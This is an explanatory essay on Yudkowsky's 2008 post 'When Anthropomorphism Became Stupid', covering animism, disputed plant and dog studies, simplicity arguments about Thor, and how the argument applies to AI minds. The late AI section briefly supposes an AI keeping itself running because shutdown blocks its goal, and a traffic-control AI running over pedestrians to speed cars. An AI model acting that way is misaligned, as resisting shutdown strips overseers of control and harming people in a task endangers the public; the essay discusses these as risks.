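# "When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid": Yudkowsky's argument about minds in nature and its use in reasoning about AI

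## What the 2008 post argues

Anthropomorphism means expecting human-like thoughts, feelings or motives in something that is not human. Animism, the belief that things such as rivers, trees and rocks have spirits or minds, is a very old and widespread form of it. On 16 August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published a short blog post about both, *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*. He argues that for most of history it was reasonable to believe that a river had a mind, and that this became an obvious mistake only when people learned what a mind consists of and what sort of process can produce one. The post is about nature and mentions AI only in passing, in a reference to a chess program. In other writings, Yudkowsky used closely related reasoning to warn against picturing AI minds as human.

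Yudkowsky worked mainly on AI at the time. Bensinger's *Minds*, an introduction to part of Yudkowsky's collected essays, describes him as a decision theorist and mathematician who works on the foundations of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can solve problems in any domain. Bensinger says this work is a major reason for Yudkowsky's interest in human rationality. The essays first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in reasoning that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

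Yudkowsky wrote the essay in August 2008, during a run of posts on morality. The previous post, *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*, has the same date and answers a reader, Tim Tyler, who had suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree about whether the fox should eat the rabbit. Yudkowsky called this "sheer anthropomorphism, in the full technical sense of the term". A rabbit eats grass, but nothing in the rabbit weighs arguments about what rabbits ought to do. Another reader then cited the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had described adult dogs and wolves pinning a misbehaving puppy to the ground, and took this as a sign that dogs have morality. That seems to be why the next post includes a puppy among the trees and rocks, where it otherwise looks out of place. Readers of the 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* miss the exchange because the book moves the essay. Read the Sequences lists it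 as the fifth of fifteen essays in *Physicalism 201*, a group on consciousness and the physical world, right after an essay on neurons.

### From river spirits to machinery

Yudkowsky starts from what a hunter-gatherer could know. A hunter-gatherer's muscles move when he wills them to, and the river moves too. When the river floods the camp, it hurts people, as a fist does, and there is usually an angry person behind a fist. The hunter-gatherer knows that lumps of flesh can think, but not why, so he has no grounds for denying that lumps of wood or water can think too. Modern people find it weird to believe that rivers have minds because nobody around them believes it. Yudkowsky warns against confusing weirdness with stupidity. People once thought it obviously stupid to claim that the Earth moves, because it seems to stand still.

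Yudkowsky thinks the discovery that people think with their brains could not have settled whether trees think too. Without knowing what a brain does, people could not rule out that a tree does the same thing. If someone cuts a nerve and the limb goes dead, something was evidently travelling along the nerve. But if that something is a mysterious spirit, it might also travel through wood by some other route.

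In his account, three later ideas changed this: the discovery that the brain is a vast tangle of connected neurons, Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, and the idea of cognition as computation. He puts no date on the change and doubts there was a sharp one. Together, the three ideas replaced the spirit with complex information processing, the work a brain does in turning what it senses into beliefs, plans and actions. That work needs a great deal of organised machinery, which one can look for.

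He then considers a tree, a river, an atom, a puppy and a rock. He gives no general test, but for these examples he implicitly asks whether the thing has machinery for complex information processing, whether that machinery shows in its behaviour, and whether any process could have built it.

Yudkowsky makes all three arguments only about the tree: he sees nothing in its biology that does such processing, he sees no sign of it in what trees do, and he argues that it could not have evolved unseen. Natural selection works only on things that make a difference, so it could not have produced machinery that never affected the tree's behaviour. Water contains no patterns that copy themselves, vary and compete over many generations, so he sees no way for a river to have acquired anything like a brain. Anger feels simple but is complex, so an atom has no room for it, and no one has seen anger in an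 atom do anything. The rock lacks even the search procedure of a chess program. Yudkowsky does not deny that the puppy has a mind, but he denies that it does moral reasoning, because this ability arose in response to more complicated social problems than a puppy faces.

For a river, the answer to all three questions is no, for largely independent reasons. A river bed holds some information in the traces of old floods, but nothing in the river takes in the state of the village on its bank, compares possible courses and picks one. The river's behaviour depends on rain, snowmelt and slope, and knowing how the villagers had insulted it would not improve a forecast. Natural selection could not have given rivers a tendency to drown their enemies, because a river that did so would not leave more offspring than a peaceful one.

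A dog meets all three criteria. Its brain is built on the same general plan as a human one, it learns and anticipates, and the same process of selection produced it. So a dog has a mind, but the test is harder to apply to the question of which abilities that mind includes. Nobody can identify the tissue that moral reasoning would require, so the answer has to rest on behaviour and evolutionary history.

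The post ends with an old Chinese story in which Zhuangzi remarks on what fish enjoy and Huizi asks how he could know, since he is not a fish. Yudkowsky adds, "Now we know." One reader asked what fish do enjoy, but the post has no answer. The three questions can guide an inquiry into fish, but someone would still have to carry it out.

### When the brain stopped being a guess

The post's history is quick and openly amateur. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and Egyptian embalmers threw it away. In the fifth century BCE, Alcmaeon of Croton named the brain as the seat of intelligence after tracing the optic nerve to it, but Yudkowsky judges that this was only a guess given the evidence Alcmaeon had. Yudkowsky does not know when it became more than a guess, but he suggests it was when someone traced the nerves and found that cutting them blocked movement and sensation.

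A reader proposed Ibn al-Haytham, who argued in the eleventh century that vision happens in the brain. The Greek physician Galen fits the description better and lived more than eight hundred years earlier. In the second century CE, Galen cut the spinal cords of living animals at different heights and noted which parts of the body lost movement and feeling. In a famous public demonstration, he cut the nerves to a squealing pig's larynx, and the pig fell silent but kept struggling. This is almost exactly the experiment Yudkowsky asked for. Galen's explanation also supports the more important part of Yudkowsky's argument, because Galen held that the nerves worked through *pneuma*, a fine breath or spirit. A person could accept all of Galen's results and still be unable to explain what a brain does that a tree does not.

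Yudkowsky also tried to find out who first concluded that the tangle of neurons was processing information, but he could not. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a paper showing that networks of simplified neurons can carry out logical operations. It is arguably a clear statement of the idea, though perhaps not the first.

Yudkowsky's example of Aristotle and the rock is weaker. The post says that Aristotle attributed to rocks an intention to roll downhill, and *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree* goes further, describing a rock that wants to be at the bottom, works out that rolling will get it there, and decides to roll. Aristotle did think that heavy bodies have a natural place and move towards it, so their fall has an end, or goal, in his sense. But in the *Physics* he denies that such bodies move themselves, because self-motion belongs to living things and anything that could start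 itself could also stop itself. Rosciglione (2026) recounts in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* that the Aristotelian tradition allowed plants nutrition, growth and reproduction but reserved perception for animals. If Aristotle denied perception even to plants, he would not have attributed intentions to rocks. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the example, but the mistake is slightly awkward in a post about anthropomorphism, because it confuses a goal in nature with a mind that has a goal.

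### What trees can do

Commenters in 2008 objected to Yudkowsky's tree example. One pointed out that trees send rootlets towards nutrients, pump poison into leaves that insects are chewing, and respond early to chemicals from distressed neighbours. This commenter had noticed nothing like a brain in a tree, but admitted to not knowing what to look for. Another observed that many tissues show electrical activity and communication between cells, and that if thinking is computation, it is unclear why a tree should not count as thinking. The post does leave a gap here, because Yudkowsky requires *complex* information processing but never says how complex it must be.

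Eight years later, *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) seemed to give the objectors strong support. The study adapted Pavlov's conditioning experiments to 45 pea seedlings, each grown in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Blue light, which peas naturally grow towards, replaced Pavlov's food, and a small fan replaced his signal. In each training session the fan ran alone for an hour, then with the light for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. For some plants the fan and light shared an arm of the Y, and for others they were on opposite arms. The light kept changing sides over three days, so that only the fan predicted where it would be.

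On the fourth day, 26 plants got the fan without the light. The fan was placed so that a plant that had learned the association would grow away from where it last had light. The other 19 plants got neither, and all of them grew towards where they last had light. Of the plants trained with fan and light together, 62% grew towards the fan, while 69% of those trained with the two apart grew away from it.

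So 17 of the 26 plants grew as the learning hypothesis predicts. That is impressive compared with the controls, which followed the last light every time. But if the fan simply disturbed the plants' growth towards light and left the direction to chance, 17 or more of 26 would still grow as predicted about one time in twelve. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, Gagliano and colleagues again saw a majority follow the fan, though only in the group they trained during the plants' daytime.

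Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the procedure with more plants and with a scorer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. Trained plants and controls did not differ significantly in either arrangement (61 plants against 60, and 42 against 40, with p-values of 0.34 and 0.39). About 40% of the plants were excluded because they grew too fast or too slowly. A more serious problem was that the control plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas all the original controls had done so. This made the experiment a weak test of whether the fan can override that tendency.

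The original team made this point at once. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, blamed stray light in Markel's cramped growth cabinet. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, replied that the lamp inside each maze supplied most of the light a seedling received. Markel was surprised instead by the original controls' perfect record after a single hour of light that followed earlier exposures from the other side. Markel also granted that the failed replication does not rule out learning in plants. That seems right, since the 2016 result has lost its support but no one has refuted it.

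Newer studies have kept the question open. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) kept mimosa plants on a cycle of two lit days and one dark day. After about two weeks, the plants moved more in the hours before a lit day than before a dark one, and the pattern persisted when the experimenters shortened the days from 24 hours to 20. They ask for replication with more controls. In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025) exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and drought together, and later to one of the two alone. They reported an associative response in three of the four genes they tracked. In a review from September 2026, Rosciglione still lists associative learning in peas as disputed and finds no support for plant intelligence in the strong sense that involves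 conscious or deliberate problem-solving.

Yudkowsky's sentence about the tree holds if "information processing" means machinery for beliefs and plans, but not if it means taking in signals and coordinating a response, which trees do a good deal of. Rosciglione treats it as well established that a wounded plant sends electrical and calcium signals that set off defences in distant parts. Darwin, whose theory Yudkowsky relies on to rule out thinking trees, compared the root tip to the brain of a lower animal. Even proof that peas learn by association would not support belief in a tree spirit who takes offence, since, as Gagliano and colleagues note, artificial networks and machines can learn that way too. The tree is a weaker case for Yudkowsky than the river, because trees evolve and their origin therefore doesn't rule out complex machinery. The conclusion about trees depends on what botanists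 have and have not found.

### Dogs and unequal pay

Readers replied more sharply to the puppy example. One said that a puppy obviously does complex information processing with neurons, as anyone with a microscope can confirm. Another held that dogs know right from wrong without language, much as they catch a ball without solving the equations for its flight. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky had denied the puppy moral *reasoning*, which leaves room for a simpler kind of morality. The same reader asked for evidence, which the post does not give, that human moral faculties came from selection over "linguistic arguments about tribal politics".

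A year later Range, Horn, Virányi and Huber tested whether dogs react to unfair treatment. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a 2018 review, describes how two dogs from the same household sat side by side while an experimenter asked each in turn for a paw and rewarded it from a bowl in plain view. Bread was the poor reward and sausage the good one. According to *A Shared Food Source Is Not Necessary to Elicit Inequity Aversion* (2019), dogs that got nothing while their partner got food stopped giving the paw. When they were alone they gave it without any reward, so the missing food cannot be the whole explanation. But they kept giving the paw for bread while their partner got sausage. *Inequity Aversion Negatively Affects Tolerance and Contact-Seeking Behaviours towards Partner and Experimenter*, a 2016 replication, found the same pattern.

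The dogs object to getting no reward but accept a worse one than their partner's, which is odd if they are acting from a sense of fairness. A 2023 study, *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms*, offers a simpler explanation, that dogs respond to whether a reward looks attainable and do not compare their share with their partner's. The wider literature has also become sceptical. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) carried out a meta-analysis of tasks in which an animal can accept or reject what it is offered, and found no such evidence. The dogs' refusal is repeatable, but it is doubtful that it shows a sense of fairness.

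None of this shows a dog weighing arguments about what it ought to do, so Yudkowsky's claim holds up on that narrow point. His comparison in *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree* is weaker. He wrote there that a rabbit eats grass just as a rock rolls downhill, and that nothing more follows from the one than from the other. But a dog, unlike a rock, changes its behaviour in response to what happens to the dog beside it. Whether any of that counts as morality depends on how the word is defined, and the post doesn't define it. One 2008 commenter asked what experiment would show that an animal was moral, and then asked the same about a human in prison for a vicious crime.

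## Was a mind behind the thunder ever a reasonable hypothesis?

Yudkowsky remarks in *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid* that anger looks simple but isn't. He had given the reasoning a year earlier in *Occam's Razor* (2007), an essay on the rule that simpler explanations deserve more trust. His example is lightning, which Norse villagers explain by supposing that a powerful being was angry and threw it. That explanation takes one sentence and a child can follow it, whereas Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, take years of mathematics to understand. By that measure, Thor, the Norse thunder god, is the simpler hypothesis.

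Yudkowsky answers that the sentence is short only because the speaker and the listener both have brains that get angry. The word "angry" refers to mental machinery the listener already has. Someone explaining a television comedy to aliens with no sense of humour would have to spell out the machinery behind humour. The thunder example goes back to a talk about AI, in which Yudkowsky (2006) suggested that people thought of thunder gods before electromagnetism because they take the complexity of intelligence for granted.

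A fairer measure of a hypothesis's complexity is how long the instructions would have to be for something with no human background, such as a computer. Yudkowsky points out that a program simulating Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one simulating an intelligent, emotional mind.

### Counting the bits

Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, turns this into arithmetic. Each hypothesis is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible data. A program N bits long starts with a weight of 2^-N, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the complexity penalty: a hypothesis starts out less probable the more information it takes to specify. Once the data are in, one multiplies by the probability that the program gave them:

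weight after the data = 2^-N × P(data | program)

The method predicts what comes next by multiplying each program's prediction by the program's weight and adding up the results. No computer can do this for every possible program, so the method serves as an ideal to judge practical reasoning against. The choice of programming language changes program length by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that runs one language inside the other.

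Yudkowsky illustrates the trade-off with six coin flips that come up HTTHHT. A program for a fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/64. A program for a coin fixed to land in exactly this order gives it a probability of 1, which is 64 times as high, but has to store the six outcomes. Storing them makes the program six bits longer and divides its starting weight by 64, so the two hypotheses end up equally probable. If storing the outcomes reduced the weight by any less, one could explain every run of flips by saying that someone had fixed the coin in advance.

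A longer program is a better hypothesis than a shorter one only if it compresses the data. In Yudkowsky's other sequence, HTHHTHHHTHHHHTHHHHHT, each run of heads is one longer than the last. A fair coin gives these 20 flips a probability of 2^-20, about one in a million. Suppose the rule takes 12 more bits to write down than the fair coin (an invented figure). The rule predicts every flip, so it saves 20 bits on the data. Subtracting the 12 extra bits leaves 8, which makes the rule 2^8, or 256, times more probable than the fair coin.

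The same accounting applies to the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Suppose we want to explain the sequence 0101010101. Someone who reports it to a friend and blames the witch still has to say that she made it come out 0101010101, so mentioning her only makes the message longer.

A reader objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a tidy sequence than a messy one. The reply was that one could then send the rule for tidy sequences and leave out the witch. The reader then concluded, seemingly correctly, that a pattern can favour witchcraft over pure chance, but not over the simpler idea that the cause is something other than chance or a witch. The reader also said that a witch with definite preferences is not an empty hypothesis, because it predicts some outcomes better than others.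 The same is true of Thor. If he struck only oath-breakers, including him in the explanation would shorten a list of who got struck, which could offset some of the length added by describing him.

### Is a second mind cheap?

The best objection to the Thor example came in 2019 from cousin_it, a commenter on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of *Overcoming Bias*. cousin_it pointed out that any description of the world has to include at least one human brain, the reasoner's own. Once it does, describing another humanlike brain should take few extra bits. Thor is improbable mostly because of his powers, which nobody has ever seen, rather than his brain. cousin_it credited the point to Peter de Blanc and Abram Demski, who had raised it in comments on the original essay, and admitted to having missed it there along with everyone else.

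Some invented numbers illustrate how much this changes. Suppose a humanlike mind takes a million bits to describe from scratch, but only ten bits to describe as "another one of those". Suppose also that the power to throw lightning takes 2,000 bits to describe and Maxwell's equations take 1,000.

| Invented costs, in bits | No humans described yet | Humans already described |
|---|---|---|
| Thor's mind | 1,000,000 | 10 |
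| Thor's power over lightning | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thor in total | 1,002,000 | 2,010 |
| Maxwell's equations | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the left-hand column, the Thor hypothesis loses by about a million bits, almost all of them for his brain. In the right-hand column, it loses by 1,010 bits, few of them for his brain. It is still hopeless, because each bit halves its relative probability. The table also understates the gap. Nerve signals are electrical, so a physics that produces human brains already includes Maxwell's equations and needs no extra bits to explain lightning. Thor's powers would still require extra bits.

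cousin_it's everyday example is a flower vase that someone finds knocked over. The wind may have done it, or a person. Nobody would mark down the person because human brains are complicated. Another commenter made the same point about a prehistoric tribesman who sees a distant fire. He may doubt that a human lit it because only a few dozen people live nearby, or because he has never seen anyone light a fire. But he would be wrong to doubt it on the grounds that brains are more complex than the other things that start fires.

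### Minds that follow from the laws and minds among the laws

The main reply in the thread was that Maxwell's equations contain no brains. In modern physics, brains result from simple laws acting on particular starting conditions, and none of those laws includes an intelligent being. On this view, the Thor hypothesis puts a mind among the laws, so all of the mind's complexity counts against the hypothesis.

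cousin_it answered that Thor isn't quite like that. In Norse myth he has a father and a mother, so he is as much a product of earlier conditions as anyone else. If a friend mentions a neighbour called Bob, nobody objects that Bob's brain is too complicated. The other side replied that Thor's family tree leads back to gods who are responsible for everything, and that Bob does not explain any basic force of nature. If someone blamed Bob's rooftop acrobatics for a noise on the roof at every full moon, one could go up and look. By the end the two had mostly stopped disagreeing. cousin_it accepted that the equations of nature are unlikely to include a humanlike mind giving orders, and the opponent accepted that lightning is a different kind of thing to explain from a law.

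Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in *Excluding the Supernatural*, four weeks after the post on anthropomorphism. Following the historian Richard Carrier, he defined a supernatural explanation as one that appeals to mental things that can't be reduced to non-mental parts. Saying that water runs downhill because it wants to be lower is supernatural in this sense, whereas equations can describe its motion without referring to wants.

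By that definition, the Thor of the myths may not be supernatural. He has a body, eats enormously and uses a hammer that dwarfs made for him. If he also has a brain, he is a very strong person with an unusual tool, and cousin_it is right that his mind adds little complexity to the hypothesis. An angry river can't have a mind of the kind already known, because those minds all run on brains and a river has none. The hypothesis would have to explain how water does the work of a brain, or add an exception to physics that makes the water move as an angry person would wish. Either addition makes it more complex again. The objection is therefore stronger against the 2007 essay, which is about Thor, than against the 2008 post, whose examples are rivers, trees and rocks.

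### What the villagers could have known

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that the people who thought of Thor had glossed over the complexity of anger, which sounds like a criticism. In 2008 he wrote that there was nothing obviously stupid about river spirits. The two claims are consistent if a hypothesis can be complex without anyone being able to know it. Someone who thinks of a mind as a simple spirit that moves flesh has no reason to penalize it for a million bits of complexity.

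cousin_it's argument gives the villagers a better defence, because it would hold even if they had understood the brain perfectly. They did not have Maxwell's equations to compare Thor with. The rival was some unknown mindless thing that also threw fire out of the sky, and it would have needed the same 2,000 bits for its powers. In the invented numbers Thor is then only ten bits behind, a factor of about a thousand. Ten storms that he predicted twice as well as the mindless rival would make that up. Everything here depends on the figure of ten, which nobody knows how to measure, but it shows how a thunder god could have been a respectable guess.

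A commenter on the original essay went further, arguing that the Norse would have done badly in life if they had measured simplicity by computer programs instead of by sentences in their own language. Their language had developed among people and animals, which really do cause a good share of what happens, so explanations that were short in Norse had a better than average chance of being true. On this view, the thunder god hypothesis failed because people investigated thunder and found a different cause. That seems the better account of Thor, and it means that the discovery of neurons, which is central to Yudkowsky's story about rivers, had little to do with the end of belief in thunder gods.

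### How the weather lost its gods

History also suggests that people stopped attributing natural events to minds in stages, and for reasons that had little to do with neurons, natural selection or computation. Thor's worshippers turned to another god. Iceland, for example, adopted Christianity around the year 1000, more than eight centuries before Maxwell, and people continued to see a will behind storms.

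Some Greeks had explained natural events without a mind behind them much earlier. The Hippocratic treatise *On the Sacred Disease*, from around 400 BCE, is about epilepsy, which healers of the time blamed on particular gods. The treatise argues that the disease is no more divine than any other and that people call it sacred because they don't understand it. It blames phlegm that blocks the flow of air from the brain. It adds that the disease attacks people of a phlegmatic constitution and spares the bilious, which would be odd if a god were sending it. The treatise holds that air gives the brain its intelligence, so it could not have explained how the brain thinks, and neither could Galen later.

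Epicurus, who taught in Athens about a century later, gave several possible causes of thunder, such as wind trapped in hollow clouds. He did not much mind which was true as long as people kept myths out of it. His Roman follower Lucretius asked why Jupiter, if he throws the thunderbolts, wastes them on deserts and the sea, hits the innocent and wrecks his own temples. Knowing Jupiter's character does not help anyone predict where lightning will strike, so this explanation fails the same test as Heinlein's witch.

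Lucretius came close to Yudkowsky's argument about the river. He wrote that fish do not live in fields, and that there is no blood in wood or sap in stones. A mind, he argued, likewise cannot exist apart from sinews and blood, so there can be none in clods of earth, in water or in the fire of the sun. He had no theory of what the sinews and blood contribute. He was generalising from the minds he knew of, and a hunter-gatherer had the same evidence. But someone who already counted the river among the minds he knew of would not accept the generalisation, and Lucretius had no further argument to offer him. Yudkowsky has one, and this is the best case for dating the change as late as he does.

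In the seventeenth century, European natural philosophers increasingly held that matter moves only when other matter pushes it. In 1637 René Descartes explained thunder as one cloud crashing down on another, like the avalanches he had seen in the Alps. In 1686 Robert Boyle criticized the habit of treating nature as an agent that hates a vacuum, since air pressure was enough to explain why water rises in a pump. Descartes was wrong about thunder, and he had no mechanism for human thought, which he believed was not the work of any machine. He could still explain storms without a mind behind them because he needed only a plausible mechanism for the storm itself.

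Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, report that rainmaking rituals in China similarly went out of fashion because people changed their minds about what causes rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed. People had met other views of the world, and they came to find it implausible that a ritual could affect rain. This doesn't directly contradict Yudkowsky, whose post is about when belief in nature's minds became obviously wrong. But his three discoveries came too late to explain why people gave the belief up.

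### Animism as a relationship

Both of these accounts treat animism as a theory about what causes floods and storms. That view goes back to the English anthropologist Edward Tylor, who made "animism" a standard term in 1871 and thought that early people had inferred the existence of spirits from dreams and death. Many anthropologists now reject it. The best-known criticism is a 1999 article by Nurit Bird-David, who lived with the Nayaka, a forest people of southern India. In her account, the Nayaka treat a thing as a person because, and for as long as, they have social dealings with it, rather than deciding beforehand that it is a person.

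Her examples include particular stones. One woman was digging for roots when a stone, as she put it, came towards her, and she took it home to live with her. The Nayaka treated other stones as ordinary. The American anthropologist Irving Hallowell had heard something similar among the Ojibwe in Canada. When he asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive, the man paused for a long time and said no, but some were. If this is what animism is, Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, who sees a flood and infers an angry river, resembles a Victorian professor more than a Nayaka.

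A large survey gives the older view some support. In 2023 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and his colleagues published a study of ethnographic records from 114 non-industrial societies. They looked for supernatural explanations of three natural misfortunes and three that people cause, and summarised the results in *God of the Gaps*, an article in Behavioral Scientist. *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social*, an earlier draft of the study by Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues, covered 109 societies and gave lower figures, counting only widely held explanations.

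| Societies with a supernatural explanation of | Published study | Earlier draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 96% | 92% |
| Food scarcity | 92% | 78% |
| Natural hazards | 90% | 84% |
| Murder | 82% | 45% |
| Warfare | 67% | 49% |
| Theft | 26% | 18% |

The gap between the two figures for murder is a reason not to rely on any single number, but in both versions supernatural explanations are more common for all three natural misfortunes than for any of the three human ones. According to The Psychologist, the Burusho of northern Pakistan are the only society with no recorded supernatural explanation of any of the six. Some of the beliefs are very close to Yudkowsky's example. The Cayapa of Ecuador, for instance, attributed lightning to the sword of a Thunder spirit. People almost everywhere have used spirits to explain things, so animism is not only a way of relating to the world.

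However, the survey cannot show that explanation came first. Jackson and colleagues looked only at harmful events, which most need explaining, so their data would not include a stone that people kept at home and considered alive but did not blame for any harm. They also counted human witches and shamans as supernatural causes, so their figures are not a count of minds in nature. And they leave open whether every people separates the natural from the supernatural.

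Jackson's team think the pattern may come partly from an evolved tendency to err on the side of caution, since it is safer to mistake a plastic bag for a jellyfish than the reverse. Willard and Russell-Wilks reject that idea because they find no good evidence, after almost thirty years, that people are biased towards detecting agents that aren't there. They cite experiments in which people facing ambiguous cues more often assumed that nobody was present. Their own theory is that people infer minds, with some effort, when something matters to them and they have no simpler explanation. A mind is a familiar kind of cause and one that people can influence, so someone who thinks a storm is angry may hope to calm it.

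This brings the two views of animism closer together, because a person who tries to calm a storm is both explaining it and dealing with it socially. Bird-David is persuasive about how a particular stone becomes a person to the Nayaka. But someone who makes offerings to a river usually expects the river to notice, and that expectation is true or false whatever the relationship means to them. Yudkowsky's argument applies to that expectation, but not to a way of life in which people greet a river and expect nothing back.

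Willard and Russell-Wilks discuss a case that is awkward for anyone who thinks mechanical explanations replace explanations that appeal to minds. In the 1930s the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how a granary had collapsed on some people among the Azande of central Africa, who blamed witchcraft. He told them that termites had eaten the supports, which they already knew. They wanted to know why it had fallen at that moment and on those people, and the termites didn't explain that. Yudkowsky would presumably say that witchcraft doesn't explain it either, unless the belief can be used to predict who will get hurt. If the belief is that witches strike people they envy, it can, and someone could have tested it by counting how often envied people were hurt.

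## How the warning was applied to AI minds

A hunter-gatherer who thinks the river is angry sees a mind where there is none. Someone who expects an AI to resent its makers may be making a different mistake, because the AI may well have a mind, though not a human one. People call both mistakes anthropomorphism, but showing that rivers have no minds doesn't show how an AI would think.

For a trained AI system, the answer to all three questions behind *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid* is yes. The system has machinery for complex information processing, since a large modern system contains billions of adjustable numbers and runs on computers that people can inspect. The processing shows in its behaviour, since current systems hold conversations and write software. Training could have built this machinery without reproduction, because it is an optimization process, meaning one that reliably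 pushes outcomes toward some target. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the system's output closer to that target. Answering yes to all three questions does not prove that the system has a mind, but it means the post gives no argument against one.

By this argument, an AI is more like the puppy than the river, and the relevant question is which abilities and motives its origins could have given it. In his warnings about AI, Yudkowsky asks what would have given a machine selfishness, anger or spite.

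### Punching an AI in the nose

Seven years before the post, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. When a human is punched, his adrenaline surges and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. A young AI might merely notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. Hitting back would seem irrelevant to it.

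To come up with the idea of retaliating on its own, the AI would have to work out that the human attacked it on purpose, and that the target was the AI as a whole and not, say, its memory chips. It would need the idea that two parties can be opponents, as in chess. It would also have to know that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans don't have to work any of this out because evolution gave them the reflex to retaliate.

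For an AI, then, retaliation would be one possible means to an end. Yudkowsky complained that people kept telling him reflexive retaliation is faster than reasoning, so a sensible AI would give itself the reflex. He replied that brains need reflexes because neurons work at about 200 steps a second, but a processor running at two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning each time. A reflex would make it perhaps 0.01% or 1% faster, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when doing so worked against its own goals.

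He treated selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human instincts revolve around an "I". In his view, selection adds this focus on the self to a mind, and a mind that never went through such selection would not have it. If someone asked his imaginary young AI about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?"

The argument about instincts is persuasive, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. An AI with any goal has some reason to keep itself running, whether or not it cares about itself, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians to speed up the cars, without malice and unaware that this is bad. He also conceded that a real AI would have read Internet archives containing thousands of hints that humans punch back when attacked. In a footnote, he added that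 a fairly stupid AI might copy this response from human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. This possibility matters much more now that AI systems learn from human writing.

### Why people can read each other

The talk in which Yudkowsky compared Thor with Maxwell's equations appeared in an online journal in the second quarter of 2006. Just before discussing Thor, he described Agent Smith, the supposed AI in the film *The Matrix*, who stays cool until he is under stress and then shows the human facial expression for disgust. Yudkowsky traced both characters to the same habit of taking the machinery behind an emotion for granted. The two cases need different corrections, because a storm can be explained without a mind, whereas understanding an AI requires finding out what machinery it has.

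Yudkowsky (2008) developed this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he had drafted by August 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. He began with the reason why humans share their emotional machinery in the first place. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each one, independently of the others. The share of individuals with all ten is then

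(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

If an adaptation required ten genes and 90% of the population had each one, only about 35% would have all ten. A gene that is useful only alongside nine rare ones helps almost nobody who carries it, so natural selection can't spread it. A complex adaptation therefore has to evolve part by part, and each new part spreads only once the parts it depends on are nearly universal. Eventually everyone has the whole adaptation and individuals differ in the details, just as all robins have wings but some may have smoother feathers than others.

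This reasoning applies within a species that reproduces sexually. An AI does not belong to one, so there is no such reason to expect it to have the human set of emotions, though this is not a reason to expect it to lack them.

The shared machinery also explains how people predict one another. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands the brain well enough to build one, yet people forecast each other's behaviour every day by making their own brain imitate the other person's. Someone who is not angry can still work out what an angry man will do by simulating a faint version of the anger in their own brain. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. It is easy because it needs no theory of how anger works, but it goes wrong when the other mind is built differently. A person can't use it to feel an emotion that humans lack.

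If Yudkowsky is right, anthropomorphism comes more from a mental tool that people can't easily switch off than from a belief about AI. He concluded that even people who knew better would still anthropomorphize it.

### Uncomp

His evidence was a psychology experiment in Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996). Students heard eight short stories about God and were then asked whether various statements had appeared in them. In one story, a drowning boy prays, and God, who is answering another prayer elsewhere, soon frees him. Some statements concerned plain facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. Others, which were not in the stories, gave God a human limitation, such as that he had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. Students answered correctly 86.2% of the time on the plain facts but only 38.8% of the time on the statements that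 limited God, though nearly all of them agreed on a questionnaire that God can do several things at once.

Another 15 students heard the same stories about Uncomp, a computer from the year 4093. It consists of microscopic disks covering every square centimetre of the Earth, which never move and have no central processor. Barrett and Keil gave the students a quiz on this description, and only one got a question wrong. The students still scored only 49.1% on the statements about human limitations, about what they would have scored by guessing, and some remembered Uncomp moving.

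Yudkowsky's chapter presents this as showing that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the statements were about attention, the senses and location, and so don't show whether the students attributed human motives to Uncomp. Attributing emotions to Uncomp would not have counted as a mistake anyway, because the description gave it a program for them.

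Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, blames the wording of the stories for students' conclusion that God deals with prayers one at a time. God helps the boy "before long", *though* he was answering another prayer. The word "though" makes sense only if one prayer might interfere with the other, so a student who draws that conclusion may simply have understood the sentence correctly.

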